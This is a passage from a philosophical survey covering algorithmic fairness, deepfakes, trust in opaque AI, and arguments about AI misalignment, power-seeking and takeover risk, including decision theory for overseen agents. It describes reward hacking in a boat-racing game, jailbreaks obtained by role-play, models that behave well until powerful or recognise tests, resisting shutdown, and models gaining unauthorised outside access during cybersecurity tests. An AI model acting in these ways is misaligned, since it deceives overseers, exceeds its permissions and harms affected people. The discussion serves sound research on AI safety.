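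Programmers often respond by hiding the sensitive attribute, but other data can stand in for it, which Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. A lender can delete race from its data, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, a program can use postcodes instead. If one group of 1,000 people has 900 living in the north of a city and 100 in the south, and a second group of 1,000 has the reverse, a program that rejects everyone in the south turns down 100 people from the first group and 900 from the second. It does this without any information about race.

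Removing the proxies as well can make predictions less accurate. Johnson considers a philosophy department that judges applicants by their publications, with names hidden. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of the papers, so the publication record is partly a proxy for gender. It is also the usual evidence that someone is good at the job. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution.

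How rigid the trade-off is depends on what the program is supposed to predict. If discrimination has affected who gets published, a prediction of future publications may be accurate while a judgement of ability based on it is not. Johnson acknowledges that standards of accuracy can contain such social assumptions. One possible remedy is to let a program use the sensitive attribute openly to correct for the proxies. Johnson endorses this in principle but does not develop it.

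A mathematical result that Johnson cites gives the conclusion firmer support. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three requirements for a fair risk score, such as an estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend:

- Of the people to whom the score assigns a 30% risk, about 30% do reoffend, and likewise for every other level of risk.
- People who go on to reoffend have the same average score in every group.
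- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in every group.

If the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no score can meet all three requirements. Somebody has to decide which one to give up, and that decision can't be calculated from the data.

### Deepfakes and the norms of recording

AI can also affect what people know by weakening evidence they already rely on, as with deepfakes, which are videos made or altered with deep learning. The philosopher Regina Rini argued that video has served as a backstop for what people tell each other. We can check a politician's account against a recording, and the politician, knowing this, has a reason to be truthful. Rini holds that video can do this because watching it is more like seeing an event than hearing about it. Once deepfakes are a real possibility, viewers have to trust whoever made the video,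 and it becomes a form of testimony. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) also considers the threat to knowledge serious, but describes it as a matter of degree, with videos carrying less information than they used to.

In the Synthese paper *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that video never gave us knowledge of the kind Rini describes. People have always been able to deceive others with cameras. Viewers could trust recordings to the extent that the people who made and published them followed social norms against deception, and lost work or reputation for breaking those norms. Deepfakes break these norms, but so do misleading edits and old footage with a false caption.

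Much of the support for this argument comes from the history of photography. In 1869, the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts led the *New York World* to ask who could trust a photograph again. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, Eugène Appert sold photographs of the Commune's supposed atrocities, which he made by posing actors and replacing their heads with those of Communards. Newspapers routinely retouched photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. By Habgood-Coote's account, photographs became more trustworthy largely because news photographers made truthfulness part of their professional identity and treated "faker" as an insult, though cameras remained as easy to misuse.

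A defender of Rini can accept all this history and still be worried, because the norms worked on photographers who had employers and reputations to lose, and many people who post videos online have neither. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* raises a further worry using a well-known philosophical example, in which a driver sees a real barn in an area full of barn façades and believes that it is a barn. The belief is true, but many philosophers deny that it is knowledge because the driver could easily have been looking at a façade. Someone who watches a genuine video may be in the same position if the internet contains enough deepfakes.

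This objection is strong for a clip of unknown origin. It is weaker for a video from an organisation that checks its footage, because what matters then is how easily that organisation could have published a fake. So Habgood-Coote seems right that the remedy must be partly social. But the precedent is less reassuring than it seems, because a New York newspaper was still printing staged composites in the 1920s, decades after journalists had turned against fakery. Habgood-Coote also argues against panic by noting that the deepfakes of 2022 were mostly crude and took skill to make, but they are a poor guide to what the tools can do now.

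### Relying on an opaque system

The account of recordings comes from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's more general theory of instruments, which Habgood-Coote describes. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintain it. If suitable norms govern their work and they follow those norms, the reader's belief about the temperature is justified, even if the reader doesn't know how a thermometer works. If they don't, the belief is unjustified even when it is true.

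This suggests an answer to whether a person may believe the output of an opaque AI system, meaning one where people cannot work out why it produced a particular output. That question is central to epistemic agency, or people's ability to act as knowers. On Goldberg's theory, a user's ignorance does not by itself rule out believing the output. A patient can rely on a scan, and a passenger on an altimeter, without understanding either.

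The makers of a thermometer understand it well enough that they can usually predict when it will fail, but the makers of a deep network often cannot. They can measure how often the network is right, but the result supports a new prediction only if the new case comes from the same source as the test cases, which is the condition in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantee. Suppose a hospital buys a program that has read another hospital's scans very accurately. If the two hospitals use different scanners, the buyer's doctors don't yet have good reason to trust the program. The program's confidence may not alert them to errors, because a deep network can be just as confident when it misclassifies an image with added noise as when it is right.

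Test results are also only as good as the labels. A hiring program may match past decisions 95% of the time because it has learned the prejudices of the people who made them. Its predictions would then be reliable evidence of whom the firm would have hired, but much weaker evidence of who would do the job well.

A person may reasonably rely on an opaque system if others have tested it on similar cases, against a standard that measures the right thing, and keep checking it as conditions change. The user needs some reason to think these checks are being done, but not the expertise to do them. Checking is harder for chatbots than for thermometers, because people ask chatbots about almost anything, and good answers to one kind of question may be little evidence about another. Their fluency also makes it easy to trust them as we trust human speakers, whom we can hold responsible for what they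 tell us. In Goldberg's theory, that responsibility falls on the people who build, run and maintain the system.

Synthese's *Epistemic Agency in the Age of AI* call also raises the possibility of injustice to people as knowers. Opacity matters here even when a system is accurate. An applicant rejected by a lender because of her postcode may know that she can repay the loan. If the staff cannot find out what produced her score, she cannot show them where it went wrong, and they may believe the score over her.

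## Misaligned goals, competition and catastrophic risk

An AI system can do well on the measure its makers chose but badly at the job they intended, as when a hiring program learns its firm's prejudices. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023), published in Synthese, examines failures of this general kind in two OpenAI systems. Dung argues that these failures are evidence about far more capable systems, which might kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humanity.

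### Alignment, capability and control

Dung considers an AI system aligned if it has the goals its designers want it to have. Alignment differs from capability, since a chess program that loses to mediocre players may still be trying to win. It also differs from control, since designers might restrain a powerful system they had failed to align, just as a person under threat may do what you want without sharing your aims. An aligned system is not necessarily beneficial either, because it can do great harm if its designers are malicious.

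Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he holds that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. In this sense, a chess program can have the goal of capturing the queen, whether or not it has thoughts.

### A chatbot and a boat

In January 2023, when Dung was writing, ChatGPT often stated falsehoods with confidence, and in one case insisted that 47 is larger than 64. Users could also get racist remarks, or instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, by asking it to pretend. OpenAI had used RLHF to discourage both kinds of answer.

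The second system played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for getting closer to the finish. The system found a place where it could circle, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and score more than it could have by racing. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training measure while failing at the task that measure was meant to represent.

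Dung gives three reasons for blaming the systems' goals and not their abilities:

- What OpenAI wanted was no harder than what it got. People can easily avoid racist remarks and steer a boat round a course, but few can write as fluently as ChatGPT or score as highly as the agent.
- Greater ability can make behaviour worse. A weaker agent might have missed the circling trick and raced as intended, and a weaker language model might miss a subtle racist association in its training text.
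- Small changes to a prompt can improve a language model's answers. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did better at reasoning and maths when the prompt told it to think step by step, so it apparently had the necessary knowledge already.

The boat agent is a convincing case. ChatGPT is a less clear one, because answering questions truthfully on every subject is harder than avoiding insults. The evidence about prompts is also ambiguous. A model that writes out its working can use each line to produce the next, so it may really be unable to solve the problem without the working. In a footnote, Dung concedes that alignment and capability cannot always be separated cleanly. ChatGPT may answer badly because it has not learned to generalise from its raters' feedback, and a more capable model might do so and behave better.

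His minimal notion of a goal makes the line even harder to draw. We could predict many of ChatGPT's mistakes by supposing that it tries to tell the truth and often fails, or by supposing that it tries to produce likely text that raters would approve of. The clearest way to test between these explanations is to ask it about something the raters get wrong. If the model is trying to win approval, better training should make it repeat their mistake more reliably.

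### Five lessons from two cases

Dung draws five lessons about misalignment:

- It is hard to predict, and sometimes hard to detect.
- It can be hard to remedy. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop ChatGPT's falsehoods and had not managed it.
- It does not depend on one way of training. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, ChatGPT had RLHF as well, and the boat agent learned from a game score.
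- It tends to make a system less useful.
- Some degree of it is the default result of machine learning, which designers can often prevent only by long trial and error.

He acknowledges that two cases are not exhaustive and that others might have different features. Both cases are also famous because they went wrong, so they can show that misalignment happens but not how often, which the claim about the default requires. His own footnotes contain an exception to the claim about usefulness. A social media company may want to show people what they will enjoy, but train its program to maximise the time they spend watching. Such a program could be misaligned and very profitable.

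### From present systems to a takeover

Dung is concerned with the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that outdoes humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and is reasonably competent in many others. To explain why an AGI might act against people, he uses two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom without defending them. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final ones. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes will both do better if nobody switches them off and they have plenty of resources.

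He sees two reasons why the risk might fall as systems improve. Companies have less incentive to deploy a misaligned system, especially a dangerous one, and a more capable model may generalise better from human feedback. He thinks other changes will outweigh these. People will find it harder to check the work of a system that reasons better than they do, for instance when it writes scientific papers. Such a system will also be better at finding gaps between the reward and the intended task. It may resist attempts to correct it or shut it down, which would prevent designers from learning by trial and error.

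An AI system may develop situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and whether they are testing it. A misaligned system with this knowledge has a reason to behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. This would undermine the hope that companies will avoid misaligned systems, because a system seeking deployment will make itself look useful.

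Dung concludes that if people build AGI in the next few decades, aligning it might be very difficult. His notion of a goal is too thin to show that such a system would resist correction. The boat agent had a goal in his sense, but no tendency to stop engineers from changing its reward. To defend its goals, a system has to represent them, foresee the change and plan against it, and neither of his cases involves anything like that.

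### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help a system achieve many goals, but denies that the system would therefore pursue it, or pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also argues that slight misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe, since a system that placed too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

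Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple illustration of the theorem, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with two places in it and stay in whichever it prefers. It cares only about where it ends up, and ranks the three outcomes from best to worst. Being off comes first in only two of the six possible rankings, so "most" rankings favour staying on.

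Thorstad replies that counting rankings doesn't show which ones an agent is likely to have. He could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rankings of these four outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With ten such states and two places in the room, the same counting method implies that ten-twelfths of possible agents would go to Dreamland. So either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for designers, or counting rankings is not a good guide to how agents will behave.

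This is a strong objection to the theorem, but his answer to the worry about misaligned training is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, so we would expect this reply whether or not the model would act on it.

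Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the older argument against other critics. They argue that a goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more power always helps, and that a sufficiently superior system could take power with little effort. This answers the objection that a takeover would take too much effort, but not Thorstad's point about the bank, because an agent that cares about people counts harm to them as a reason against the robbery, however easy it is.

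### The 2026 evidence

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left it with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI also describes a model that was given a test made impossible by a misconfiguration, and that ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Both cases fit Dung's claim that misbehaviour is hard to predict, and the second looks like a far more resourceful version of what the boat did.

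Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions falsely described its environment as a simulation without internet access. Dung infers misalignment once he has ruled out a lack of capability, but a capable system with good goals can also do harm if it is misinformed. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and missed the fourth because the search omitted some transcripts. The missed incident supports the lesson about detection, though the model hid nothing. Anthropic then raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

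Detection may also be getting harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute also states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended, which fits the lesson that misalignment is hard to remedy.

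Models have also become better at recognising tests, which is close to what Dung predicted about situational awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version of the model in the institute's cybersecurity test. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, investigators found internal signs of test awareness that a judge linked to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

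A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't by itself evidence of deception, and a model that suspected a test everywhere, including in ordinary use, would never think it could misbehave unobserved. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it.

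### If alignment works

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that successful alignment would also be dangerous, because an AGI that reliably did what its operators wanted would give them enormous power, and no human can plausibly be trusted with it. A misaligned AGI would be useless to a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it. They think that some methods could in principle reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making misuse easier, but that many current alignment techniques probably make it easier. Their remedies include good governance and methods of controlling AI that don't depend on its goals.

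Developers could also combine several techniques, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. After comparing seven techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared. One is that developers may refuse to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance they lose by making a system safe.

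### The tragedy of the AI commons

A company that pays this tax bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which all would be best off if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, which Synthese published in 2022, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) used a model of this dilemma to study when AI researchers will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. An earlier survey had counted at least 84 documents containing such principles, none of them legally enforceable.

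In the model, everyone starts with an endowment *b* and belongs to a group of *N* people. Cooperators follow the guideline, which costs them a fraction *c* of their endowment. If fewer than *n*\* members cooperate, then with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a fraction *m*. A cooperator's expected payoff is therefore

$$\pi_C = \begin{cases} b(1-c) & \text{if at least } n^* \text{ members cooperate} \\ b(1-c-rm) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

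A defector always gets *cb* more than a cooperator in the same group. Cooperating can still be worthwhile, because one person's contribution may take the group over the threshold. If *P* is the chance that the others are exactly one contribution short, cooperating is the better choice when *P* × *rm* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.1, *rm* is 0.5, half the group must cooperate, and each of the others cooperates with probability one half. Cooperating is then the better choice only if *P* exceeds 20%. *P* is 37.5% in a group of five, which needs three cooperators, but about 17.6% in a group of twenty, which needs ten. It is therefore better to cooperate in the smaller group and defect in the larger one.

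LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 people who tend to copy those with higher payoffs and sometimes change strategy at random. With their settings, a person copies someone earning 0.1 more about 62% of the time. Depending on the parameters, the population spends most of its time near universal defection, in a stable mixture of cooperation and defection, or, rarely, near universal cooperation. Cooperation does better when groups are small, the cost of cooperating is low and people perceive a high risk of serious loss. People respond to the probability of a loss multiplied by its size (*rm*), so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as the certainty of losing a tenth.

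The paper recommends starting with modest, voluntary agreements among small groups such as individual laboratories, and not bundling many demands together. This advice is sensible for research ethics but poorly suited to catastrophic risks. In the model, a group that cooperates is safe whatever other groups do, but if one laboratory released an AGI that disempowered humanity, the careful laboratories would be harmed too.

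LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the risk may do less harm than understating it. But people who find out that a risk was exaggerated could ignore the next warning, and the model has no way to represent this.

### Newcomb's problem and the overseer

Synthese had begun to collect work on rational choice and AI before these papers appeared. CSER's *Synthese Special Issue "Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) invited papers on causality, game theory, the foundations of probability and decisions with limited resources, due by 15 February 2018. The guest editors were Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich, and Yang Liu and Huw Price of Cambridge. Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) is one of the papers labelled as part of the issue.

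In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both gets you $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to end up richer. Greene (2018),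 in *Success-First Decision Theories*, answers that this does not vindicate their theory, because its success does not carry over to other problems.

The dispute matters for AI because software is easy to copy, and a program that knows how its copy will choose is in much the same position as someone facing the predictor. Oesterheld considers an agent that tries only to get the highest score from an overseer, as a reinforcement learner tries to get reward. The overseer wants the agent to make money. Either of them may reason causally or evidentially, and what the overseer sees before giving the score determines whose reasoning decides the agent's choice.

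If the overseer sees the money, the score depends only on the amount, so the overseer's decision theory doesn't affect the score. A causal agent reasons that taking both boxes will earn $1,000 more, so it takes both. An evidential agent takes one box because it expects that choice to earn $990,000.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, it has to estimate how much money the agent got. An evidential overseer gives a score of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty gives 500,000 for one and 501,000 for both. The agent's choice now directly causes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree on which choice gets the higher score.

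| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Causal | Either | Both boxes |
| The money | Evidential | Either | One box |
| Only the choice | Either | Causal | Both boxes |
| Only the choice | Either | Evidential | One box |

Oesterheld proves the general result by comparing $E[U \mid a]$, the expected value after learning that the agent did *a*, with $E[U \mid do(a)]$, the expected value if an outside intervention made the agent do *a*. The intervention removes any evidence the choice gave about the past.

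The result complicates Dung's definition of alignment, because an agent can have the goal its designers intended and still make different choices than they would. Designers who want the agent to follow their own decision theory should score an action before they see its results, but Oesterheld notes that such scores are less accurate and may slow learning. An overseer who looks at both the action and its results needs an agent with the same decision theory. Oesterheld left open which theory, if any, describes the learning algorithms that engineers use. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues have since studied that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for algorithms that learn to estimate the value of their actions.
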